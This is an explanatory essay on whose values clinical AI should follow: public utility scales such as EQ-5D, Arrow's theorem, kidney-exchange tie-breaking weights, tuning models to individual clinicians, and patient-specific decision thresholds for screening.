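Value-sensitive design, the method that McDougall contrasted with her own proposal, defines a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life. Friedman and colleagues divide the work into three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the design develops. In conceptual investigations, designers identify whom the system affects and which values are at stake. In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys and observation to find out how people prioritise those values and whether they act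 on them. In technical investigations, they examine how features of the design support or hinder those values.

The method covers people who never use the system. *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* (Borning, Friedman and Kahn, 2004) describes the users of a hospital chart system as doctors, nurses and other health workers, and patients and their families as "indirect stakeholders". A designer who consulted only users would leave out the patients. But the list of people affected can grow without limit, so somebody has to decide whom to include.

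McDougall took the planning simulation UrbanSim as her precedent. Its designers, Borning and colleagues, distinguished explicitly supported values, which the software upholds for everyone, from stakeholder values, which matter to some people but not necessarily to others. They chose fairness, accountability and democracy as the explicitly supported values. Stakeholder values included property rights, affordable housing, open space and short commutes. UrbanSim does not rank stakeholder values but tries to provide measures for them. This can be demanding, because the designers needed a much finer map to be fair to people who wanted walkable neighbourhoods than they would have needed for cars alone.

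A clinical system could follow the same division. It could be built to be similarly accurate for different groups and to display the evidence honestly, while leaving each patient to weigh survival against comfort. This answers much of the majority objection, because the values the system imposes on everyone help minorities pursue their own. It does not help with allocating kidneys, where someone still has to rank the competing claims. Borning and colleagues leave such disputes to the democratic process, and they accept that their software could not repair a fundamentally flawed process.

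Designers often look for shared values in workshops. For the COPD app, Ziegfeld and colleagues first talked to a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients. They turned the dilemmas these people described into three fictional scenarios. Participants in a two-hour pilot workshop then used the scenarios to identify the values at stake. Designers then have to make each value specific. Well-being, for instance, might become a norm of reducing flare-ups, and then a requirement that the app calculate the risk of one and recommend how to prevent it.

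The pilot workshop had three participants, all from the researchers' own institute. Ziegfeld and colleagues reasonably present its results only as an illustration of the method, and a real system would need a much broader group. When Long and colleagues searched for studies of health AI that included elements of value-sensitive design, only nine of 819 articles qualified. Most of the nine focused on values such as trust and autonomy, with little attention to equity or justice, where shared rules are most needed.

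### EQ-5D, a public scale for health

Another approach is to ask a large sample of the public to assign numbers to states of health. EQ-5D is a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, EQ-5D-5L, has five levels of severity for each, giving 3,125 possible combinations. A value set converts each combination into a utility, where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and negative numbers are for states worse than being dead.

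*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) is based on interviews with a representative sample of 1,200 adults. Interviewers used the time trade-off method, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a health problem. Someone who thinks 10 years in a health state is as good as 7 years in full health gives that state a utility of 0.7. Each person valued 10 states, the interviews covered 102 states in all, and a statistical model estimated the rest. The worst possible state had a utility of −0.567. Anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities lowered utility relatively more than in the UK value set from the 1990s.

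The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses these numbers to judge whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service. In a consultation document, NICE describes the new set as a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. That set has applied to all of NICE's standard analyses for adults since August 27, 2026, according to *EQ-5D population norms for England*.

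The change made some treatments look better and others worse. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by their utility. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* found that the new set raised the QALYs gained from life-extending cancer treatments by 12.5% on average. For non-cancer treatments that improved quality of life without extending life, the QALYs gained fell by 37.5%.

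Both effects occur because the new set gives almost every health state a higher utility, especially the severe ones. Suppose the utility of a severe state rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and that of a mild state from 0.7 to 0.8. An extra year in the severe state is now worth 0.5 instead of 0.3, but improving the severe state to the mild one for a year is worth 0.3 instead of 0.4. Patients who need relief rather than more years can lose out, although neither their illness nor the drug has changed.

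A designer could use these public utilities as defaults in a system that advises individuals, but the majority objection would then apply directly. In the example of the operation with an expected utility of 0.95, suppose the public rates life with the illness at 0.90. The system would recommend surgery to everyone, including the patient who rates her life at 0.98 and would be risking death for an improvement she values little. A public average is reasonable for deciding what a health service should fund, since one budget has to serve everybody, but it is a poor substitute for asking a patient how she rates her own life.

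### Arrow's theorem

Combining people's values is difficult even when everyone has stated them clearly. Suppose a hospital committee has to decide whether a triage tool should put urgency, expected benefit or time spent waiting first, and its three members rank these options differently.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urgency | Benefit | Waiting time |
| B | Benefit | Waiting time | Urgency |
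| C | Waiting time | Urgency | Benefit |

Two of the three members prefer urgency to benefit, two prefer benefit to waiting time, and two prefer waiting time to urgency. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle and give no consistent ranking, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a method for combining rankings might have to meet:

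- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

No method meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and three or more options. Shared values are still possible, but whoever designs the method has to decide which condition to give up, and that is a value judgement too. The conditions rule out a dictator but don't protect a minority from a majority.

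Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so one way round it is to collect more information, such as how much better one option is than another. Researchers do this for EQ-5D by asking people for quantities. They then have to assume that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's, and Arrow thought it made no sense to add up different people's utilities. The time trade-off makes the numbers comparable through a convention that gives full health and death the same values for everyone. Someone who fears death much more than their neighbour does might object to that convention.

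### Public judgements in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues built a complete example of a system that uses public values. Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange matches these patient-donor pairs so that the donors can give to each other's patients. Software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants.

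Sometimes several sets of swaps are equally large. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both. In the standard algorithm, technical details of the software determine which patient misses out. The researchers wanted public judgements to break these ties instead.

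The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first asked 100 people which characteristics a kidney policy morally should and should not take into account. Age was the most popular characteristic to include, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drinking, came second, followed by general health problems unrelated to the kidneys. Most participants did not consider race acceptable.

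The researchers then made two versions of each of the three characteristics and combined them into eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 people each chose between the profiles in all 28 possible pairs, which took an average of seven minutes.

The researchers turned these choices into weights using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile *i* a score *p<sub>i</sub>*. The probability that a participant prefers profile *i* to profile *j* is *p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*). They estimated the scores that best fitted all 8,092 choices and set the highest at 1.

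| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
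| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Arrow's theorem implies that a method like this must fail at least one of the conditions, and here it fails the last. Each profile's score depends on its results against all seven others, so removing one profile from the survey could change the order of two that remain.

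The new algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the weights. Then, among the sets of swaps that achieve that number, it chooses the one with the highest total weight. The researchers required the maximum number of transplants because they had never asked participants to choose between different numbers of patients.

In 20 simulations of five years each, both algorithms matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched patients with every profile at about that rate. When the public's weights were used to break ties, patients with the top profile were matched with a kidney nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

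Almost all of the effect fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A 70-year-old heavy drinker in one of these pairs lost much of his chance of a transplant, while a similar man in an easier pair lost very little. Nobody in the survey had been asked about that difference. The exact weights hardly mattered, since evenly spaced weights in the same order gave nearly the same results.

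Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, and expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) give further reasons for caution in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* They interviewed 20 members of the US public about similar choices and learned things that quick choices between pairs of profiles don't record. Four people changed their opinions during the discussion, six lacked confidence in some of their judgements, and 17 wanted AI used cautiously and with significant human oversight.

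The weights also show how a majority can override a minority. According to the model, about 70% of participants would favour the 30-year-old with skin cancer who rarely drinks over the healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily. In a tie between these two, the algorithm always favours the patient with skin cancer, so the other 30% have no influence on the result.

In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) tries to fix this by estimating how weights vary across the population instead of using a single set. Whenever a new pair joins the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random from that distribution and uses it to rank possible recipients of that pair's kidney. Less common views therefore sometimes determine the ranking. In her simulations, kidneys went to patients who ranked higher by the sampled preferences, and the total number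 of transplants did not fall. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured with the same sampled preferences the algorithm was designed to satisfy. The random draw can also give two identical patients different priority, so being fairer to minority opinions makes it harder to treat like cases alike.

### The Human Values Project

Most attempts to find shared values have been small or confined to one country. In *The Human Values Project* (2025), Kohane proposes an international effort to collect far more evidence, with triage as the motivating example. A major part, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record both the decisions people make and those they think they should make. The study would cover a wide range of clinical situations and include lay people as well as professionals.

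Kohane has tried something similar on a very small scale. He decided which patient should take priority in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients, and gave the same cases to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. Harvard Magazine reports that the models agreed with him on straightforward cases but much less on ambiguous ones, especially when both patients had acute needs. He called himself a "one-person expert panel", and the test measures only how closely the models matched one doctor. A larger study would measure how far doctors and patients agree with each other, which matters more for deciding whether there are shared values to build in.

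Shared values may well differ from place to place. When someone at a conference in 2025 asked Kohane whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, he replied that models can and should be adjusted to local differences. The project aims to test models in settings such as rural India and Chinese and American cities. Adjusting models locally would protect communities whose values differ from a global average, but it would not protect people who disagree with their neighbours.

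The project still seems to be at an early stage. Mount Sinai's account of a lecture Kohane gave in December 2025 describes an international initiative, led by his department, to measure how AI models respond to ethical dilemmas in medicine and how far they can be aligned. The account includes aims but no results. Kohane also said that a model built on general norms will sometimes fail an individual patient. He suggested developing personal models for patients, their carers and their doctors, which could flag cases where the general model does not fit.

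## Should a system follow the values of the clinician who uses it?

The clinician is the third party with a claim to set the system's values. A personal model for each doctor would weigh treatment options by that doctor's values, so two cardiologists who disagree about how aggressively to treat a dying patient would each get advice that matched their own view. Clinicians have some good reasons to want this, but the patient bears the consequences.

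### Responsibility, conscience and ignored advice

Clinicians are responsible for how they use a system's advice. If a drug causes a serious bleed, the patient will ask the doctor why she gave it, and the software's ranking is a poor justification if she thought it was wrong. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, collect rules that put the clinician in charge. The American Medical Association, for example, wants a human to be able to override the model in nearly all medical decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard its output. These rules protect a doctor's power to reject advice, but they don't require the advice to agree with her. She can take full responsibility for a decision after reading a recommendation she thinks is wrong.

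Clinicians have a stronger claim to a system that follows their values when conscience is at stake. Some object on moral grounds to taking part in abortion or assisted dying, and many health systems let them step aside. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a less familiar case from a 2026 article by Goldberg and colleagues. A young woman in hospital with heart complications of anorexia refuses supplements and has not eaten more over 24 hours, though her weight is stable. Clinicians had to decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Her autonomy was the priority for 47% of them, and preventing imminent harm was the priority for 53%.

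A doctor who thinks force-feeding a patient would be gravely wrong should not have to do it because a program recommends it. But her objection covers only her own actions. If the system also removed tube feeding from its list of options, her values would determine which treatments the family and the next doctor on the ward hear about. The hospital can let her hand over the case without changing the system's advice.

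The practical argument is that clinicians may ignore advice that clashes with their judgement, as the Copenhagen dispatchers seem to have ignored the cardiac arrest alerts. They might be more willing to consider the facts if a system started from their own priorities. A cardiologist who worries a lot about strokes could keep that priority and still learn from the software that she overestimates how often a drug prevents them. This is the most attractive version of clinician tuning because it leaves her beliefs open to correction, but it only works if the system can distinguish her values from her beliefs.

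### Why choices don't reveal values

Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2024), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, set out a model that shows how hard this is. A doctor chooses between an intensive treatment, which is better for high-risk patients, and a milder one, which is better for low-risk patients. She sees only a noisy signal of which kind of patient she has, and treats intensively when the signal reaches her threshold *τ*:

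*τ* = [ln(*Δ<sub>L</sub>* / *Δ<sub>H</sub>*) + ln(*p<sub>L</sub>* / *p<sub>H</sub>*)] / 2*γ*²

*Δ<sub>H</sub>* is how much better the clinician thinks it is to treat a high-risk patient intensively than mildly, and *Δ<sub>L</sub>* is how much better she thinks it is to treat a low-risk patient mildly than intensively. Both can include her fees and personal tastes as well as the medical benefit. *p<sub>H</sub>* and *p<sub>L</sub>* are the shares of high-risk and low-risk patients she expects to see, and *γ* is her diagnostic skill.

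Suppose one doctor expects half her patients to be high-risk, but thinks that undertreating a high-risk patient is four times as bad as overtreating a low-risk one. Another thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, but expects 80% of his patients to be high-risk. Multiplying the expected odds that a patient is high-risk by the relative harm of undertreatment gives four for both doctors, so if they are equally skilled, they will make the same choices. If half of the patients are in fact high-risk, the first doctor's choices reflect a strong preference for avoiding undertreatment, while the second doctor's reflect an overestimate of the risk. A system that learned from their past decisions could not distinguish the preference from the mistake and would reproduce both.

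The model also implies that both terms matter less as diagnostic skill improves, because a doctor who can see which patients are high-risk has less need to rely on her leanings. Better diagnostic software could therefore reduce some differences between doctors without anyone settling whose values to use.

### Cowboys and comforters

In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) measured how much these leanings matter in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They surveyed cardiologists, primary care doctors and patients, then compared the answers with Medicare spending in 74 regions. The main analysis included 985 doctors and 1,516 patients.

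The doctors read about patients with severe heart failure who had symptoms even at rest and were already taking the best available drugs. Cutler and colleagues called doctors "cowboys" if they would usually recommend intensive treatment that went beyond the guidelines, and "comforters" if they would usually discuss palliative care. About 24% were cowboys and 37% were comforters, with a few in both groups. The patients surveyed answered questions such as whether they would want a respirator to live another month, or drugs that made them feel better but might shorten their lives.

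The table shows how much of the regional variation in spending over the last two years of life each set of answers explained.

| Answers included | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Shares of cowboys and comforters | 36% |
| The same, plus how often doctors schedule follow-up visits | 62% |
| Patients' preferences alone | 20% |
| All of the above | 66% |

Regions where the share of cowboys was 15 percentage points higher spent about 12% more. The extra spending doesn't seem to have helped patients much. In a separate analysis of 560,392 heart attack patients, regions with more cowboys spent more, but the share of cowboys did not predict whether patients survived the year.

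Cutler and colleagues also estimated that if there were no cowboys and every doctor was a comforter who followed the guidelines on follow-up visits, end-of-life spending would fall by 35% and total Medicare spending by up to 12%. They acknowledge that the calculation is conjectural.

The study probably understates the role of patients, because its questions were hypothetical and it had only about 20 patients per region, who could not be matched to their own doctors. When the outcome was total spending rather than end-of-life spending, patients' preference for comfort did have a significant effect. The result also may not apply to younger people. Currie and colleagues cite a later study, which found that the same doctors' leanings had less influence on the care of privately insured patients.

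Cutler and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect beliefs about which treatments work, so this is only indirect evidence about doctors' values. The distinction hardly matters for a system that copies its user, since it would copy both beliefs and values. Tuning software to each clinician would preserve the variation, because it would reinforce each clinician's recommendations, even those for more intensive care than guidelines support.

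Variation among clinicians at least makes second opinions useful. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that models, by contrast, answer consistently even in cases that sharply divide physicians. But few people dying of heart failure seek a second opinion.

### Which of the doctor's values?

A doctor may not have a single set of values for a system to follow. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) gave US primary care doctors one of two scenarios and randomly assigned them either to imagine being the patient or to recommend a treatment to a patient.

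The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients* describes the two scenarios. In the first, two operations for colon cancer each cure 80% of patients without complications. After one operation, the remaining 20% die within two years, while after the other, 16% die and 4% survive with a complication such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. In the second, a new strain of bird flu kills 10% of the people who catch it. A treatment would cut total deaths to 6% but leave 4% permanently paralysed, usually in the legs. In both scenarios, the doctor is deciding whether 4 people in 100 should die or live with a complication.

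| Scenario | Doctors | Chose the deadlier option for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 242 | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Bird flu | 698 | 62.9% | 48.5% |

Each doctor answered only one version, so the study can't show how many individuals would apply a double standard, but it does show that the designers of a clinician-tuned system would get different answers from doctors depending on which question they asked.

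The doctor's choice for herself is a bad basis for advice, because it reflects how she would feel about a colostomy. Doctors also disagree with each other about such choices. *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies* reports that university cancer specialists often reached no consensus when asked what they would do if they had various cancers themselves. The specialists presumably had much the same knowledge, which suggests that personal values played a part.

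A doctor's recommendation is a better basis for the system than what she would choose for herself. Ubel and colleagues suggest that giving advice can protect doctors from emotions that distort their own choices, though they consider the best option in both scenarios debatable. But the patients in these scenarios were imaginary and had expressed no wishes, so doctors could only guess what they would want, whereas a doctor can ask a real patient.

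If a doctor doesn't ask about a patient's preferences, her own may determine the treatment. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* cites work by Scherr and colleagues on men with prostate cancer, in which the doctor's recommendation influenced the treatment choice more than the patient's preference did. The recommendation depended mainly on the patient's age and tissue results, not on his attitudes. Software that repeated the doctor's view would probably make it even harder for the patient to disagree, although he is the one who would live with the side effects.

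### Kohane's triage experiment

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested the separate question of whether a system can follow one clinician at all. In July 2024, he tried to tune three language models to his own choices, using 200 pairs of simulated patients competing for an early appointment at a primary care clinic. The models chose between the patients in each pair three times without help and three times after reading 100 other pairs along with his choices.

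Kohane measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often two decision-makers agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If both pick the first patient half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so a kappa of 0.2 means they agree on 60%.

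| Model | Agreement with Kohane, before → after | Agreement between the model's own runs, before → after | Alignment Compliance Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.26 | −0.14 → 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.09 → −0.16 | −0.37 |

The examples helped GPT-4o a little and made the other two models worse. The models also gave very different answers when they repeated the task, so they hardly had stable priorities to tune.

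The Alignment Compliance Index, Kohane's measure of how well tuning works, adds the change in a model's agreement with the doctor to the change in agreement between its own runs. A model can therefore score well even when it agrees less with the doctor. In another test, Kohane told the models to put first whichever patient stood to gain more quality-adjusted life-years. GPT-4o's agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but its index was 1.07, the highest in the study, because its three runs had become identical. A hospital that wanted software to follow a particular doctor would need to look at the two changes separately.

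A smaller test is more informative about personal values. Kohane made 20 pairs in which one patient's illness was clearly more serious, such as heart failure against high blood pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with him on every pair without seeing any examples. He then changed the rule so that patients with eye pain always went first. The model's agreement fell to 0.31 and was still 0.31 after 81 examples. Its choices already matched the priorities that most doctors would have, but it did not learn an unusual one from the examples.

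The models behind these results are several generations old, and they worked through long files of patients in a chat window, which may explain some of the inconsistency. Kohane also left open whether models vary more than clinicians do. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues showed that people aren't fully consistent either, so perfect agreement with one doctor isn't a realistic target.

A later test used an easier target and got much better results. Mugu (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, compared three models with the majority view of five physicians on 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. Agreement (kappa) was between 0 and 0.32 at first, and rose to between 0.73 and 0.82 after repeated changes to the prompts. But Mugu tested the prompts on the same 44 cases used to improve them, so the gains might not carry over to new cases.

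Some of the cases also had more to do with rules than with values. In one, a teacher brings a nine-year-old with a broken elbow to hospital, and the question is whether a surgeon can perform a non-urgent operation. Gemini first answered yes. It answered no after a rewording that more or less revealed the answer by asking whether the surgeon had the necessary consent.

Putting examples in a prompt may also be a weak way to tune a model. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) compared this method with three kinds of further training, using more than 8,000 treatment records, and found that prompting with examples was not robust for decisions with several stages. But few doctors have thousands of records suitable for further training, and the training would also copy the doctor's mistakes. There still seems to be no published test of whether a current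 model can learn one clinician's values and apply them to new cases.

### When is a clash worth keeping visible?

If a system were successfully tuned to a doctor's values, she would lose a second opinion on value judgments. Agreement is reassuring when it comes from a source that could have disagreed, and this system could not disagree with her about values. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a related danger, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call false confirmation, in which the doctor becomes more confident because the system agrees with her, though both are wrong. Tuning would make this more likely when the mistake is in how she weighs competing considerations.

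Pozzi and colleagues work through an invented case. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. The patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to monitor the patient without drugs.

Other writers have proposed general rules for such disagreements, and Pozzi and colleagues find problems with all of them. If Dr Parker defers to the system, she may ignore information it lacks, such as the patient's fear of blood thinners after a bad experience. If she overrules it, she may lose a useful warning. Calling in another doctor takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and if she does so only when she and the system disagree, she assumes that it is safe to act when they agree. Pozzi and colleagues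 would rather she ask where the disagreement comes from. She might then choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had first suggested.

Whether the disagreement should stay visible also depends partly on its source. If the patient's earlier bleeding wasn't entered in the system, someone should add it and run the system again, and the disagreement may disappear. If Dr Parker and the system are using the same facts, but the system gives more weight to preventing another clot and Dr Parker gives more weight to avoiding a bleed, more data won't settle it. The patient may well have a view on which is worse, and the disagreement is a good reason to ask. A system tuned to Dr Parker's values would have recommended monitoring, and nothing on the screen would have prompted the question.

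Pozzi and colleagues don't want a standard protocol for all disagreements, which leaves a lot to the judgment of doctors who may be tired. Showing every clash of values would also add to alert fatigue. It seems reasonable to show one when both options are medically defensible, the difference would matter to the patient, and there is time to talk. The doctor also needs to know that the clash is about values, which she can't learn from a recommendation alone.

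Goldberg and colleagues propose labels that would help with this. Developers would test each system on cases where values conflict and state on the label, for instance, whether the system leans towards intervention or towards saving resources. In one of their examples, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. Both recommendations are defensible, and a doctor who saw only one would have little reason to suspect that money had influenced it.

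## How can one patient's values be turned into a recommendation?

For a patient's values to settle a clash like the one over Dr Parker's blood thinners, software needs them in a form it can calculate with. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, her values can set the decision threshold. For a choice between treatments, the patient's values can set the weights on survival, side effects and anything else that differs between the options. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but getting trustworthy numbers from a patient is much harder. The examples below assume that this has been done.

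### From two harms to a threshold

Suppose software estimates from a woman's mammogram that her probability of cancer is *p*. Recalling her for a biopsy helps her if she has cancer and harms her if she doesn't. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines these effects as differences in utility. The net benefit, *B*, is how much better acting is than not acting when the disease is present. The net harm, *H*, is how much worse acting is than not acting when the disease is absent.

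Recall therefore has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*, and it is the better choice when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Rearranging gives *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*), so the decision threshold is *H* / (*H* + *B*). The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this threshold for treatment decisions. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) covers cases where the doctor can also order a test first, which have two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

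Only the ratio of *B* to *H* affects the threshold, so the harm of a needless biopsy can serve as the unit for both. Ruth, Mei and Sara are invented patients whose scans all show a 6% probability of cancer, but they differ in how much they value catching a cancer.

| Patient | *B*, in needless biopsies | Threshold | Expected gain from recall at 6% | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 20% | 0.24 − 0.94 = −0.70 | No recall |
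| Mei | 9 | 10% | 0.54 − 0.94 = −0.40 | No recall |
| Sara | 49 | 2% | 2.94 − 0.94 = 2.00 | Recall |

Software with a common threshold of 10% would recall none of them. That suits Ruth and Mei, but it leaves Sara 2.0 units worse off, which to her is as bad as two needless biopsies. A common threshold of 2% would suit Sara but send the other two for biopsies they would rather avoid. But the three patients differ only on scans in the middle. At 1% nobody would be recalled under any of the three thresholds, and at 30% everybody would.

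The formula also works backwards. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way.

### Which part of the threshold belongs to the patient?

*B* depends on how well the treatment works as well as on values, because catching a disease does more good when the treatment is more effective. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and similar events but gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, such as a stroke. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when a person's risk of a heart attack is above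 10%, because at that risk it prevents a heart attack in 1% of people and harms another 1%. If the drug prevented 20% of these events, the threshold would drop to 5%, even if nobody's values changed.

Djulbegovic and colleagues separate the two parts by giving the patient's values a term of their own. In a case like this one, their formula is

threshold = *v* × (rate of serious harm) / (share of events prevented)

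where *v* is how bad the patient considers the harm relative to the event. With *v* at 1, the first drug has a threshold of 10%, as before. For somebody who thinks a stroke is twice as bad as a heart attack, it is 20%. The two rates come from trials, so a doctor can change *v* without touching the evidence.

They also warn against counting the same thing twice. For example, someone who has already had a blood clot takes blood thinners to prevent another. If a model uses the chance of another clot as the probability of disease, and again to work out how bad the disease is, it counts the clot twice. They solve this by treating the underlying condition as certain and comparing the risk of the event, here another clot, with the threshold, as the calculation for the heart drug does.

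A personal threshold can also lead to the wrong decision if the predicted probability is wrong. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all a model's predictions by ten. The model would still rank patients in the same order, so a common measure of accuracy would not change, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4%. If his threshold was 10%, he would turn down a biopsy he would have wanted had he known his true risk.

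### The case against built-in thresholds

For *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI* (2021), Birch, Creel and colleagues asked members of groups affiliated with three US universities how AI should be used in cancer screening. In a 2022 commentary, they drew on the answers to argue that developers should not build one threshold for everybody into diagnostic software.

Birch and colleagues' main example is breast screening. A radiologist reads a mammogram and decides whether to recall the patient, whereas many AI systems produce a probability, and someone then has to choose the threshold for recall. If the programmer chooses it and the screen shows only "recall recommended", the clinician can't tell how close the case was to the threshold. Choosing a threshold means weighing missed cancers against false alarms, and patients weigh these differently. Birch and colleagues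 conclude that the software should either show the probability or take the patient's own values into account. They compare six ways of organising the decision.

| Pathway | What the software produces | Who decides | Patient's values used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A probability | A clinician who knows the patient's values | Yes |
| B | A recommendation based on a personal threshold | A clinician who can overturn it | Yes |
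| C | A probability | A clinician who doesn't know the patient's values | No |
| D | A recommendation based on a fixed threshold | A clinician who can overturn it | No |
| E | A recommendation based on a fixed threshold | The software alone | No |
| F | A recommendation based on a personal threshold | The software alone | Yes |

They want more research on A and B and have concerns about the rest. Pathway C shows that displaying the probability achieves little if the clinician never asks what the patient wants. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news article about the commentary, mentions personal thresholds set by software only in the version without a doctor. It reports that the team prefers to give doctors the probability. The article leaves out pathway B, the closest of the six to McDougall's value-flexible design.

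The choice between A and B depends on whether one trusts the clinician or the software to weigh the patient's values. In A, the clinician must turn those values into a threshold in her head, and the Medicare study of cowboys and comforters suggests that her own leanings could easily affect the result. In B, the software does the calculation and she can check it, but she may be tempted to accept the result without asking the patient anything.

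Most people in the survey were comfortable with AI only if a human also read the scan. Most also disliked the idea that a radiologist or an algorithm might hide uncertainty from them, or deal with it without considering their values. Members of advocacy groups probably think about these questions more than most patients do. In a larger survey of 518 patients, reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 71% preferred AI as a second reader of mammograms, and fewer than 5% were comfortable with AI reading them alone. These results are evidence against E and F, but they don't help to choose between a personal threshold and a fixed one.

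### A questionnaire borrowed from finance

Birch and colleagues suggest finding out what patients want by adapting the questionnaires that financial advisers use. These ask investors how much they agree with statements about risk, such as that they prefer steady investments even if the returns are lower. A version for screening might ask whether a patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer.

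Someone still has to convert the patient's agreement with a statement into a threshold, by deciding whether "strongly agree" means 2% or 8%. If a developer decides this alone, the tool again has a value judgement built into it. A safer questionnaire would work out the patient's threshold and then show her what it implies, for example that she would accept 49 needless biopsies to catch one cancer, so that she could say whether that sounds right.

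Such a check would catch some strange settings. Stanford HAI suggests that a patient who wants to avoid treatment might have the threshold set at 90% or higher. By the formula, that setting means the patient considers a needless procedure at least nine times as bad as missing the disease. Hardly anybody thinks this about a needless biopsy and a missed cancer. Stanford HAI meant the figure only as an illustration, but it shows how easily a reasonable-sounding percentage can misrepresent a patient's values.

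Birch and colleagues concede several difficulties. The wording of questions can sway the answers. A patient who usually hates false alarms may feel differently about a particular scan, so she needs a way to override her profile. Many people have never heard of overdiagnosis, which is finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble, so they can't weigh that risk. Others have no preference or would rather not give one, so the software needs a sensible default.

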